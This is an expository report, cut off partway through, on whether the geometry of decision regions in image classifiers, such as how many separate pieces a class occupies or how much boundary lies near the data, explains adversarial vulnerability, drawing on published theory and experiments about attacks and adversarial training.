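# Whether the geometry of class decision boundaries in image classifiers determines adversarial vulnerability

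## The question, and what decision regions and adversarial attacks are

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that someone has slightly altered to make the classifier return a wrong label, although a person would see no meaningful difference. Researchers described the effect in neural networks more than a decade ago and still disagree about its cause. One family of explanations is geometric. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, each with one label, and an attack moves an image a short distance across the boundary between two regions. The question is whether the shape of those regions, especially the number of separate pieces that make up a class, determines how far an attack must move an image.

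The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015). The network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's scale, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same. The researchers had computed the added pattern from the network, though it looks like random noise.

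### Perturbation size and margin

Research in this field often uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes, and at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, an image is a list of 150,528 numbers. If each number is treated as a coordinate, an image is a point in a space of 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions, called the input space. A perturbation is an arrow from one point in this space to another, and its size depends on the norm, which is the rule used to measure its length.

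The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change in any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so each value may change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between dark and full brightness. If all 3,072 values change by that much, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is enough to change one value by half its range or every value by a little over two steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes this ℓ2 budget as the weaker threat. On ImageNet, the common ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

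The margin of an image is the distance, in a stated norm, from the image to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. If the classifier labels an image correctly and the margin is larger than the budget, no attack within the budget can succeed. If the margin is smaller, a successful attack exists, whether or not anyone finds it. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly under the worst perturbation found within the budget.

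A failed attack does not prove that an image has a large margin, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of images that no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify. For a few networks, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound. One small network on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this kind of test, has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under attack and a proven lower bound of 32.24%, so the true figure lies between them. Most networks on the leaderboard have no such proof.

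### How attacks search for the boundary

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search method for an attacker who can read the network's weights. The loss grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label, and its gradient with respect to the pixel values gives the direction in which a small change raises it fastest. PGD takes a step in that direction, usually changing every coordinate by the same amount when the budget is ℓ∞. It then projects the result by moving any value that exceeds the budget back to the budget's edge. It repeats the step and the projection a fixed number of times. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trains on ImageNet with five steps of 2/255 and a budget of 4/255, so without the projection the steps could add up to 10/255. More steps search more thoroughly but take more computation, which is why *Revisiting adapters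 with adversarial training* (2022) uses two steps in training and 40 in evaluation.

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the margin, such as a badly chosen step size or an uninformative gradient. AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls the standard tool, runs four attacks and needs no tuning. Two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximize different loss functions. FAB searches for the closest boundary crossing. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradient. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Shortened evaluations can overstate robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs three of the attacks on a quarter of the test images and reports accuracies about 0.5% above the leaderboard's.

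Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a small example in the guide to *RobustBench*. They take 50 CIFAR-10 images and a network with some resistance to attack, which labels 46 of them correctly. Under plain PGD, the network still labels 58% of the 50 correctly. APGD-CE changes the label on 19 of the 46, and APGD-DLR then changes one of the remaining 27, for a robust accuracy of 52%. This is lower than with PGD because the search improved, while the margins stayed the same.

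The main defence reuses the attack. In adversarial training, the network learns from images perturbed to cause errors. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes it as a min-max problem, which one can write as

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with the label y, S(x) for the set of images within the budget around x, and L for the loss. PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner maximum, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images it finds.

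### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

The leaderboard puts the effect of this defence in plain numbers.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

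The adversarially trained network that made PGD the standard method in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10, so the record has risen by about 30 points since then. The current leader needed 300 million synthetic images in training. These are the best figures on RobustBench, but better ones may exist elsewhere. Bunzel went through 186 of its models in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. He also gives higher top scores of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, both for a method called MeanSparse, but those come from AutoAttack alone. A further attack lowered MeanSparse's CIFAR-10 score to 73.10%, and the leaderboard's best known value for it on ImageNet is 58.92%.

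Robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. The ImageNet rows seem to show the opposite because the robust network there is a larger and newer design than the ordinary one. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were on average 7.59 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points less accurate on ImageNet.

Any geometric explanation must account for why, under ordinary training, the boundary passes within the budget of practically every test image that the network classifies correctly, in every class. Because every class scores zero, these figures cannot help explain why some classes are weaker than others. Explaining that requires smaller budgets, direct measurements of the margin, or networks that adversarial training has already made partly robust.

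### Decision regions, boundaries, components and clusters

A classifier computes one score per class and returns the label with the highest score. In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) define the decision region of class j as the set of all points x where the score F_j(x) exceeds F_k(x) for every other class k. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores tie and the label changes. Its curvature at a point is how much it bends there. Its density-weighted area weights each part of the surface by the density of data around it, so parts far from any real image add almost nothing.

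A decision region can consist of several separate pieces, called components. Two points are in the same component exactly when a path can join them without the label changing. (Topologists distinguish connected sets from path-connected ones, but the two notions coincide for the open regions of a continuous network.) Path-finding experiments search for these label-preserving paths in real classifiers, and a theorem guarantees that every decision region of certain narrow networks is connected.

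The number of components also depends on which points are allowed. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so real images lie in a box within the input space. A U-shaped region whose bend lies outside the box has one component in the whole space and two inside the box. Beise and colleagues construct a small network with a decision region that splits this way, although their theorem limits the shapes its regions can take in the whole space.

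A cluster is a group of real images of one class that lie close together in a stated space. Photographs of dogs, for example, might form one cluster of close-up heads and another of whole animals on grass. These clusters would exist without a classifier, whereas a component depends on the labels the classifier gives to all points, including the vast majority that will never correspond to a photograph.

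### Input space and feature space

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces are called its activations, or features. Each image is a point in that layer's feature space, with its features as coordinates. In this report, "feature space" means the feature space of the last layer before the output unless another layer is named.

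A toy network shows how much the two spaces can differ. Its input is an "image" with only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, which can be negative. The network computes a feature u, which equals x₁ when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and a feature v, which equals −x₁ when x₁ is negative and 0 otherwise. It labels the image A if u + v is greater than 1 and B if it is less.

In feature space, the region of A is a single component, everything on one side of the line u + v = 1. In input space, u + v is the absolute value of x₁, so A has two components, one where x₁ is above 1 and one where x₁ is below −1, with a strip of B between them.

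If one cluster of A images lies around (2, 0) in input space and another around (−2, 0), their features form two clusters, around (2, 0) and (0, 2), within one region. The straight path between these clusters in feature space passes through (1, 1), where the label is A. But no image has those features, because u and v cannot both be positive. Since a path in feature space can run through points that no image reaches, we cannot use it to infer anything about a path in input space.

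Distances also differ between input space and feature space. The image (2, 0) is 1 unit from the boundary in input space, while its features are about 0.71 units from the boundary line. Multiplying both features and the threshold by 100 increases the feature distance to about 71 but doesn't change any image's label or input-space margin. Attackers perturb pixels, so the input-space margin determines whether they succeed. For example, RobustBench lists ClusTR, a defence that trains a network to group images into clusters in feature space, with 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

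### Why a class has only one region in the last feature space

Discussions of vulnerability sometimes describe a class as occupying "several separated regions in feature space". This can mean several clusters of images or several components of the decision region. In the last feature space of a standard network, only the first is possible.

The reason is that the output layer of such a network is linear. Write z for the list of features. The score of class j is w_j · z + b_j, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Class j beats class k when

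(w_j − w_k) · z + (b_j − b_k) > 0

and the points that satisfy one such inequality form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat surface. The region of class j is the set of points that satisfy the inequality for every rival k, an intersection of half-spaces. Beise and colleagues write a class's region at the last layer in the same form as a step in a proof about input space.

Any point on the straight segment between two points z and z′ in the region can be written as tz + (1 − t)z′, with t from 0 to 1. For each rival, the left-hand side of the inequality at that point equals t times its value at z plus (1 − t) times its value at z′. Both values are positive, so their mixture is too, and the whole segment lies in the region. The region is therefore convex, which means it has one component. The softmax function that usually follows the scores doesn't change the region, because it keeps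 their order. The argument depends on the linear layer, because a classifier that compared the features with several stored prototypes per class could have several components per class even in this space.

For example, suppose a classifier has two features, z₁ and z₂, and three classes, with scores z₁ for class A, −z₁ for class B and z₂ for class C. Class A has the highest score where z₁ is positive and greater than z₂, B where z₁ is negative and −z₁ is greater than z₂, and C where z₂ is greater than the absolute value of z₁. These regions are three wedges that meet at the origin, with C at the top, A on the right and B on the left.

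Suppose that the images of A form two clusters, around (3, 2) and around (1, −4). The midpoint (2, −1) has the scores 2, −2 and −1, so it belongs to A, as does every other point between them. If a cluster of B images lay at that midpoint, the network would mislabel it, and no other output weights could label all three clusters correctly. The earlier layers would have to move the clusters first. The nearest boundary to the A cluster at (3, 2) is the one with C, about 0.71 away, while the nearest to the A cluster at (1, −4) is the one with B, 1 away. Clusters of the same class can therefore differ in their exposure even when they lie in the same region.

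A class can have several components in input space. Suppose the earlier layers compute z₁ = |x₁| − 1 and z₂ = x₂ from a two-pixel image, which folds the input plane along the line x₁ = 0. The wedge of A then corresponds to two separate pieces of input space, one with x₁ above 1 and one with x₁ below −1, while B and C keep one piece each. Images around (4, 2) and (−4, 2) lie in different components of A but form a single cluster in the last feature space, because the fold sends both groups to the area around (3, 2). Images around (4, 2) and (2, −4) lie in the same component but form two clusters. We therefore cannot infer the number of components in input space from the number of clusters in the last feature space, since there may be more components than clusters or fewer. The same folding can happen between any two layers, so a class may also have several components in the feature space of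 an earlier layer.

### The competing explanations

According to the fragmentation explanation, a class whose decision region is split into more separate pieces has more boundary within an attacker's reach, which makes it easier to attack. According to the merging explanation, networks are vulnerable because they join separate clusters of a class into one region. A third view is that the number of regions per class does not affect how vulnerable a classifier is.

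## The case that more separate regions expose more boundary

In the fragmentation explanation, a classifier is weak when many images have margins smaller than the attacker's budget ε. Each extra component of a class needs a boundary around it, and if that boundary runs through a part of the space where images are common, it brings more of them within the attacker's reach. Based on a theoretical analysis in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) expect classifiers with several disconnected regions to be more vulnerable to small perturbations.

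### From boundary area to the share of data at risk

Take a small, nearly flat patch of boundary with area a, in a place where the data have density ρ, meaning a share ρ of all data per unit of volume. The points within ε of the patch fill a slab that extends ε to either side. Its volume is 2εa, so it holds a share 2εaρ of the data. Adding up all the patches gives

share of data within ε of the boundary ≈ 2ε × ∫ ρ dA

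where the integral runs over the whole boundary and equals the density-weighted boundary area. For evenly spread data, this is a standard way to define area. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, write it as the limit of the volume within ε of a surface, divided by 2ε, as ε goes to zero. Mathematicians call that limit the Minkowski content.

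The approximation fails when two sheets of the boundary lie less than 2ε apart, because their slabs overlap. It also fails when the boundary bends too sharply, and in high dimensions even a gentle bend matters. For data spread evenly around a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the share of data within 0.001 of the sphere is about 3.5 times what the approximation gives, because volume grows quickly with radius. For the approximation to hold near a sphere, ε has to be small compared with the radius divided by the number of dimensions.

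The slab is 2ε thick under the ℓ2 norm, but under ℓ∞ its thickness depends on the direction the patch faces. If the patch faces along a single pixel coordinate, the slab is still 2ε thick. If it faces equally along all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the slab is √3072, or about 55, times as thick, because the attacker can change every value at once. Two boundaries with the same weighted area can therefore expose very different shares of the data to an ℓ∞ attack.

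The simplest example of extra components adding boundary is a line. Suppose the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a classifier divides the line into m equal intervals that alternate between classes A and B, matching the true labels. The density is 1 at each of the m − 1 cuts, and points within ε of a cut are at risk, so the share at risk is 2ε(m − 1). This formula is exact as long as the intervals are at least 2ε wide. At ε = 0.01, the share is 2% for m = 2, when each class has one component, and 18% for m = 10, when each has five. Robust accuracy therefore falls from 98% to 82%, while clean accuracy stays at 100%. The same numbers apply in any dimension if the classifier cuts a cube of side 1 into parallel slices, since each cut then has an area of 1.

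### Why a flat boundary is the most robust for Gaussian data

The line example compares classifiers on two different tasks, since the correct labels change with m. Fawzi and colleagues instead compare every possible way of dividing the same data. They assume that a generator g produces each image from a list z of d independent random numbers, each drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The space of these lists, called the latent space, is different from both input space and feature space. A classifier that labels images also labels every latent point z, by labeling the image g(z).

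The argument rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Φ(a) denotes the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. If a set S in latent space has probability Φ(a), the set of all points within a distance η of S has probability at least Φ(a + η). Half-spaces reach this minimum, much as balls have the smallest surface for a given volume. For example, the half-space where z₁ is below a has probability Φ(a), and expanding it by η moves its boundary to a + η, so its probability becomes Φ(a + η).

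To apply the inequality to a classifier, choose a class i and let S be the union of all the other classes, with probability Φ(a_i). When S expands by η, it takes in exactly those points of class i that lie within η of another label. Their probability is at least Φ(a_i + η) − Φ(a_i). Since no point belongs to two classes, these amounts add up:

share of points within η of another label ≥ Σ_i [Φ(a_i + η) − Φ(a_i)]

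Theorem 1 states this for distances between images. It assumes the generator is smooth, meaning that two latent points a distance t apart produce images at most ω(t) apart. The latent distance η in the sum then becomes ω⁻¹(η), the latent distance at which the bound ω equals η.

With two equally likely classes, both a_i are 0 and the lower bound is 2(Φ(η) − 1/2), which a flat boundary through the origin reaches. At η = 0.1, this boundary puts 8.0% of points at risk. The area formula gives about the same result, since the boundary's weighted area is about 0.399 and 2 × 0.1 × 0.399 is about 0.080. With three or more classes, the lower bound still holds, but no classifier reaches it, because a space cannot be divided into three or more half-spaces.

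The same theorem implies a minimum level of vulnerability even when each class has a single component, so fragmentation can account only for vulnerability above that minimum. With two equally likely classes, at least half of all latent points lie within 0.67 of the boundary. In 100 dimensions, a typical latent point is about 10 from the origin, so a change of about 7% of that length is enough to move half the points across the boundary.

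### The checkerboard

Fawzi and colleagues use a checkerboard to illustrate how far a classifier can fall short of a flat boundary. The checkerboard divides latent space into cubes of side 1. A point's class depends on whether the sum of its coordinates, each rounded down to a whole number, is even or odd. Crossing any face of a cube changes the sum by one and so changes the label.

A point is more than η from the other class only if every coordinate is more than η from the nearest whole number. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the share of points within η of the other class is at least 1 − (1 − η)^d. At η = 0.1 in 100 dimensions, this bound is 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%, compared with 8.0% for the flat boundary.

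The bound is valid and conservative. Its proof relies on the bell curve only rising or only falling within each unit interval, so the chance that a coordinate is safe is at most 1 − η. The safe part of the interval has length 1 − 2η, and the fractional part of a standard normal number is very nearly uniform, so the true chance at η = 0.1 is about 0.8 per coordinate. The chance that all 100 coordinates are safe is then 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion, so practically no point is safe.

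Less extreme boundaries help distinguish the effect of the number of components from the effect of their shape. All the boundaries below divide the same 100-dimensional Gaussian data into two equally likely classes.

| Boundary | Components | Share within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, through the origin | 1 and 1 | 8.0% |
| Sphere around the origin, radius about 9.97 | 1 and 1 | about 11% |
| Two parallel planes, 1.35 apart | 2 and 1 | 12.7% |
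| Parallel planes at every whole number of z₁ | 4 and 4 with nearly all the data | 20% |
| Checkerboard | One per cube | over 99.99% |

Splitting one class in two raises the share of points at risk by more than half compared with the flat boundary. The sphere raises it almost as much without adding a component. Cutting along one coordinate at every whole number still leaves 80% of points safe, but the checkerboard cuts along all 100 coordinates, so every point has boundaries on all sides. It also has far more components, with 2^100 cubes, about 10^30, meeting at the origin alone. The checkerboard shows that fragmentation can make a classifier extremely vulnerable, but not how much a handful of extra components would raise the share at risk.

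### How the theory compares with trained networks

The checkerboard calculation assumes that latent points are Gaussian and that distance is measured in latent space. A latent step of 0.1 may change many pixels a lot or hardly at all, depending on the generator. The calculation also uses the classifier's own labels, so it counts points near the boundary whether or not their labels are correct.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10. They trained a generator that takes 100 latent numbers as input, then searched for the shortest change that altered the label a network assigned. The table gives the distance within which they could change the label of a quarter of the points, as a fraction of the typical length of a latent point or an image. Wide ResNet is a common type of image classifier.

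| Type of change | Upper limit from Theorem 1 | Wide ResNet, ordinary training | Wide ResNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent point | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 |
| Image, to another image the generator can make | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Image, any perturbation | 0.10 | 0.00020 | 0.0020 |

In latent space, the distance to the ordinary network's boundary is about a fifth of the theoretical maximum. Fragmentation could produce that shortfall, but so could a curved or poorly placed boundary. The network's distances come from a search that may miss the nearest boundary point, so the true distances may be shorter.

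The last row describes the attacks used to measure robust accuracy. The ordinary network is about 30 times weaker against arbitrary perturbations than against changes that lead to another image the generator can make. Adversarial training increases the distance tenfold for arbitrary perturbations but only by a fifth in latent space. Most of the improvement therefore concerns images that the generator cannot make. These images have no place in latent space, so counting components there would miss this part of the problem.

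Theorem 2 in the same paper shows that this gap is avoidable in principle. Any classifier can be converted into a new one that gives each image the label the original gives to the nearest image the generator can make. The smallest perturbation of any kind that changes the new classifier's label is at least half the size of the smallest one that changes the original's label while staying among generated images.

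### Adversarial training as a penalty on perimeter

If too much boundary near the data causes vulnerability, a successful defence should reduce it. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove that an idealized form of adversarial training does so. They consider two classes and allow the classifier to be any region A, with label 1 inside and label 0 outside. They count errors directly, where ordinary training would use a smooth loss. Adversarial error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy, then satisfies

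adversarial error = ordinary error + ε × Per_ε(A)

Per_ε(A) is a kind of perimeter. It is the sum of two shares of the data, divided by ε. The first share belongs to class 0, lies outside A and is within ε of A. The second belongs to class 1, lies inside A and is within ε of the outside. Bungert and colleagues call this perimeter nonlocal because it counts data in a strip around the boundary as well as on it.

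The proof divides the points where an attacker can produce an error into two kinds: those the classifier already mislabels, and those it labels correctly but that lie within ε of the boundary. The ordinary error counts the first kind and the perimeter term counts the second, so the equation is exact for any budget, any distance and any distribution of data, including a finite set of images.

The perimeter term can be smaller than the share of data near the boundary, because only correctly labelled points count towards the perimeter. On the line, every label is correct, so the perimeter is 2(m − 1) and the term is 2ε(m − 1), as before. Where the two classes mix smoothly across the boundary, the classifier already mislabels about half the nearby data, so the term is about ε times the weighted area instead of 2ε times.

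When the perturbation budget is large enough, a classifier with fewer components can have a lower adversarial error even though it mislabels more of the data. On the line with ten intervals, which starts with A and ends with B, the classifier that labels everything correctly has an adversarial error of 54% at ε = 0.03, all of it from points near the nine cuts. Another classifier labels everything below 0.9 as A and the rest as B. It mislabels four of the B intervals, or 40% of the data, but its single cut exposes only a further 6%. Its adversarial error is therefore 46%, while its clean accuracy is 60% instead of 100%. Real robust networks show a milder version of this trade-off.

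Bungert and Stinson prove that as the budget shrinks to zero, the nonlocal perimeter converges, in a sense suited to minimization problems, to an integral over the boundary. When the data densities are continuous, this integral is the density-weighted boundary area. Under a further smoothness condition, some subsequence of the solutions of adversarial training approaches, in the same limit, a classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter among those with the lowest possible ordinary error.

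In one of their examples, data from two classes lie on a line from −2 to 2. The classes are equally dense between −1 and 1, so a single cut anywhere in that stretch gives an ordinary error of 25%. The weighted perimeter is 3/16 for the cut at −1, because the data just to the left are thinner, and 4/16 for every other cut in the stretch. As the budget shrinks, adversarial training therefore favours the cut at −1. All of these classifiers have one component per class, so the penalty affects where the boundary lies but not the number of components.

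These results support the view that adversarial training penalizes boundary area. They are less direct evidence about real networks, which usually have many classes, use a smooth loss, can represent only some boundaries, and are trained against only approximate attacks. Bungert and Stinson's limit also requires the data density to stay above a positive minimum throughout the domain, which excludes empty gaps between groups of images.

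Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, examines how quickly the share at risk grows with the budget. The setting is a smooth data surface of m dimensions inside input space. Huang divides the surface into pieces on which the margin behaves uniformly. Theorem 8 concerns the share of data on one piece that becomes vulnerable when the budget rises from δ to δ + t. For small t, this share grows in proportion to t^γ, with

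γ = (m − d)/β

Here d is the number of independent directions along the data surface in which the margin stays constant to first order, and β describes how the margin rises in the remaining directions. In the regular case, the margin changes steadily in one direction and stays constant in the others, so d = m − 1, β = 1 and γ = 1. The growth is then linear, as in the area formula. Other local geometries give other powers. The result depends on the assumption that the margin rises as a power of distance.

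The pieces Huang calls "escape components" are parts of the data surface, not components of a decision region. Theorem 8 therefore supports the link between local boundary geometry and vulnerable data, but it doesn't relate either to the number of regions in a class.

### Why component count may not predict vulnerability

For small perturbation budgets, a large density-weighted boundary area means by definition that much data lies near the boundary. Experiments can test only the fragmentation explanation's other claim, that classes or classifiers with more separate regions have a larger weighted area. Testing it requires counting the regions around real images and estimating boundary area, both of which are difficult.

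Extra components add risk only when data lie near the extra boundary, as the line example shows. If the ten intervals stay the same but the data form ten tight groups at the intervals' centres (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), every group is 0.05 from the nearest cut. No point is then at risk for any ε below 0.05, although each class still has five components and there are still nine cuts. The density at the cuts is zero, so the weighted area is zero too.

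Ten groups on a short line have to crowd together, which limits their margins, but in high dimensions they can stay far apart. If each group sits on its own coordinate axis, one unit from the origin, any two groups are about 1.41 apart. A classifier can then assign label A inside a ball of radius 0.7 around each A group and label B everywhere else. Every group is at least 0.7 from the boundary, and A's region has as many separate components as there are A groups. In 3,072 dimensions, this construction gives the same margin for two groups or two thousand.

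A defender of the fragmentation explanation can reply that training doesn't necessarily place the boundary in the middle of a gap, since a cut anywhere between two groups separates them. Suppose each of the nine cuts on the line falls at a random point between neighbouring groups, which are 0.1 apart. At ε = 0.01, a cut has a 10% chance of falling within ε of a given neighbouring group. The eight inner groups have cuts on both sides and a 19% chance of being at risk, while the two end groups have a 10% chance, for an average of 17.2%. With only two groups, at 0.25 and 0.75, the chance is 2%. Random placement therefore restores almost the same contrast as evenly spread data.

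In higher dimensions, a group can have boundary on many more sides. If each of n independent cuts has a 10% chance of being within reach, the chance that at least one is within reach is 1 − 0.9^n, or 88% for n = 20. This seems to me the most plausible form of the explanation for data with gaps, though it depends on how many differently labelled neighbours a group has and where training places the boundary between them.

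The shape of the components also matters, because the same number of components can add a lot of boundary or almost none. Suppose the data are evenly spread and a classifier labels ten equal balls as A instead of one large ball with the same total volume. In d dimensions, this multiplies the total surface by 10^(1/d), which is about 3.2 in two dimensions, 1.02 in 100 dimensions and less than 1.001 in 3,072. If the components are parallel slices instead, each new cut adds a full cross-section in any dimension.

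A class can also have a long boundary without being fragmented. If a unit square is divided into ten vertical stripes, alternately A and B, a strip 0.001 high along the top edge can join the A stripes, and a similar strip along the bottom can join the B stripes. Each class is then a single component, shaped like a comb that interlocks with the other. At ε = 0.01, about 19% of evenly spread data is at risk, slightly more than the 18% for ten separate stripes. In three or more dimensions, thin bridges could join all the cubes of each class in the checkerboard and still leave nearly every point at risk.

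### A fragmented class also exposes its neighbours

Splitting one class into separate regions can also expose more of the other, because every piece of boundary has a class on each side. In the earlier example of evenly spread data on a line, suppose A occupies the first and last quarters and B the middle half, so that A has two components and B has one. At ε = 0.01, the two cuts expose 4% of the points in each class, compared with 2% if a single cut divided the line in half. The risk for B therefore doubles, even though B remains in one piece.

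The unfragmented class can be the more vulnerable of the two. If A has the first and last thirds of the line and B has the middle third, each class still has a total length of 0.02 at risk. This is 3% of A but 6% of B, because B has half as much data. A class's vulnerability at small budgets depends on the weighted area on its own side of the boundary, divided by its share of the data. A study that only compares fragmented classes with their neighbours could therefore find no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction, even if fragmentation had made both more vulnerable.

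## The case that joining a class's separate clusters causes the weakness

The merging and fragmentation explanations both start from the idea that images of one class may form several clusters, with images of other classes between them, but they reach opposite conclusions. In the merging explanation, a classifier can keep its boundary far from all the clusters by fitting it around each one separately. If it joins them instead, it may have to run a single region past another class's images or apply one rule to clusters that have little in common, and either can bring the boundary close to real images.

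Some of the evidence concerns networks that cannot produce separate regions for a single class, and the rest concerns networks that could learn a detailed boundary but learn a simple one instead.

### Networks too narrow to have separate regions

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that every decision region of certain narrow networks is connected in input space. The theorem applies to a network of any depth that meets three conditions:

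- The width, or number of units in a layer, never increases from the input to the last hidden layer.
- The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, is continuous, strictly increasing and able to reach every real number.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank, so no unit's weighted sum is a combination of the others'.

The weights do not have to come from training. The leaky ReLU, which keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, meets the second condition, but the ordinary ReLU does not because it sets negative values to zero.

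The proof works backwards from the last feature space, where each class has a single convex region. A strictly increasing activation that reaches every value has a continuous inverse, so undoing it keeps a connected region connected. Undoing the weighted sums does too if the layer is no wider than the one before it, because every list of outputs then comes from some input, and the inputs that share an output form a point, a line or a larger flat set. If the layer is wider, its outputs fill only a thin slice of its space, and a connected region can meet that slice in several separate pieces.

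The paper's abstract summarizes the width condition as no layer being wider than the input, but this does not guarantee that each class forms one connected region. Nguyen and his co-authors give a counterexample with two inputs, a layer of one unit and then a layer of two. One class consists of two separate half-planes, where x₁ + x₂ is above 2 or below −4. The first layer reduces the input to one number, and the second layer is wider than the first. They also construct a ReLU network with two units in every layer and full-rank weights in which one class has two components.

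Networks with a single hidden layer and leaky ReLU were trained on a two-dimensional task where one class lies in separate pieces. With two hidden units, the decision boundary was roughly a straight line. With three, one more than the number of inputs, the network could produce separate regions.

### Paths past the images of another class

Nguyen and colleagues argue that connected regions are a weakness when the true classes are disconnected, because the network must join the pieces through inputs that should get another label. They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values.

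In the first experiment, they rotated one image of the digit 1. Rotations between −5 and 5 degrees made up the "red" class. Rotations between −20 and −15 degrees and between 15 and 20 degrees made up the "blue" class, so blue had two clusters with red between them. They generated 2,000 training images per class and trained a network with one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLU units. The network labelled every training image correctly and its weights had full rank, so the theorem implies that the blue region was connected.

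They looked for a connection by altering an upright digit slightly until the network labelled it blue. They drew a straight line from a left-leaning 1 to this adversarial image, and another from the adversarial image to a right-leaning 1. They sampled 10,000 steps along each line, and the network labelled the images blue with high confidence. Many of these images looked like ordinary members of the red class.

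Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search on all ten MNIST digits with a network of 200 hidden units. They found a path between two different-looking 5s that passed through an adversarial image of a 4. The network labelled every image on the path as a 5.

These paths show that the joined region passes very close to another class's images, but they are weaker evidence that joining the clusters caused the vulnerability. In a network that meets the theorem's conditions, the region labelled blue has only one component, so some path must connect any adversarial image labelled blue to the real blue images, whatever made the network vulnerable. The experiment also shows that this path can be as simple as two straight segments. The theorem does not determine where the connection between the blue clusters runs, and 784 dimensions leave ample room for it to stay far from the red images. A comparison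 with wider networks, which can separate the two blue clusters, would have tested the causal claim more directly.

The theorem also doesn't cover most image classifiers in common use. The first layer of ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet, computes 64 values at each of 112 by 112 positions, or 802,816 outputs from 150,528 inputs. That is more than five times the width the theorem allows. ResNet-50 also uses ordinary ReLUs, which the theorem excludes. Its decision regions may still be connected, but the theorem doesn't prove that they are, and networks this wide are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

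### Removing images that might require bridges

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, looked for the same effect in CIFAR-10 networks. They suppose that classifiers join all the images of a class into one connected region. If a few images lie far from the rest, the network has to build "bridges" to them through parts of input space with little data. They hypothesize that adversarial examples lie on these bridges, so removing the outlying images from the training set should make the network more robust.

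To find such images, they trained ten small networks from different random starting weights for 25 passes through the data. They called a training image "illusive" if all ten always misclassified it. They then trained a deeper network separately on the full dataset, the dataset without illusive images, and the dataset without the same number of randomly chosen images. When no defence such as adversarial training was used, the network trained without illusive images had the highest accuracy on adversarial test images but slightly lower accuracy on clean ones.

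The random removal rules out training set size as the reason, but it doesn't show that bridges were involved. Li, Fan and colleagues did not locate any bridges, and they describe the test as indirect. The same result would also follow from the fragmentation explanation, since a network may enclose an outlying image in a small region of its own, and removing the image removes that region and its boundary. Mislabelled or ambiguous photographs would also count as illusive, and fitting them can distort a boundary whether or not a bridge joins them to the rest of their class.

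The study's choice of attack also limits the evidence. It uses the fast gradient sign method, a single gradient step chosen for being fast and weak, so the higher accuracy may not reflect larger margins.

The group also tried to prevent unnecessary bridges by letting a network represent each class with several clusters. The network put almost all of each class's images in one cluster, so the attempt did not produce a usable comparison.

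### Data with several clusters per class

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed version of the merging explanation, which doesn't depend on narrow networks or bridges. The paper analyses a network that could keep the boundary far from every cluster, and proves that ordinary training leads it to a less robust solution.

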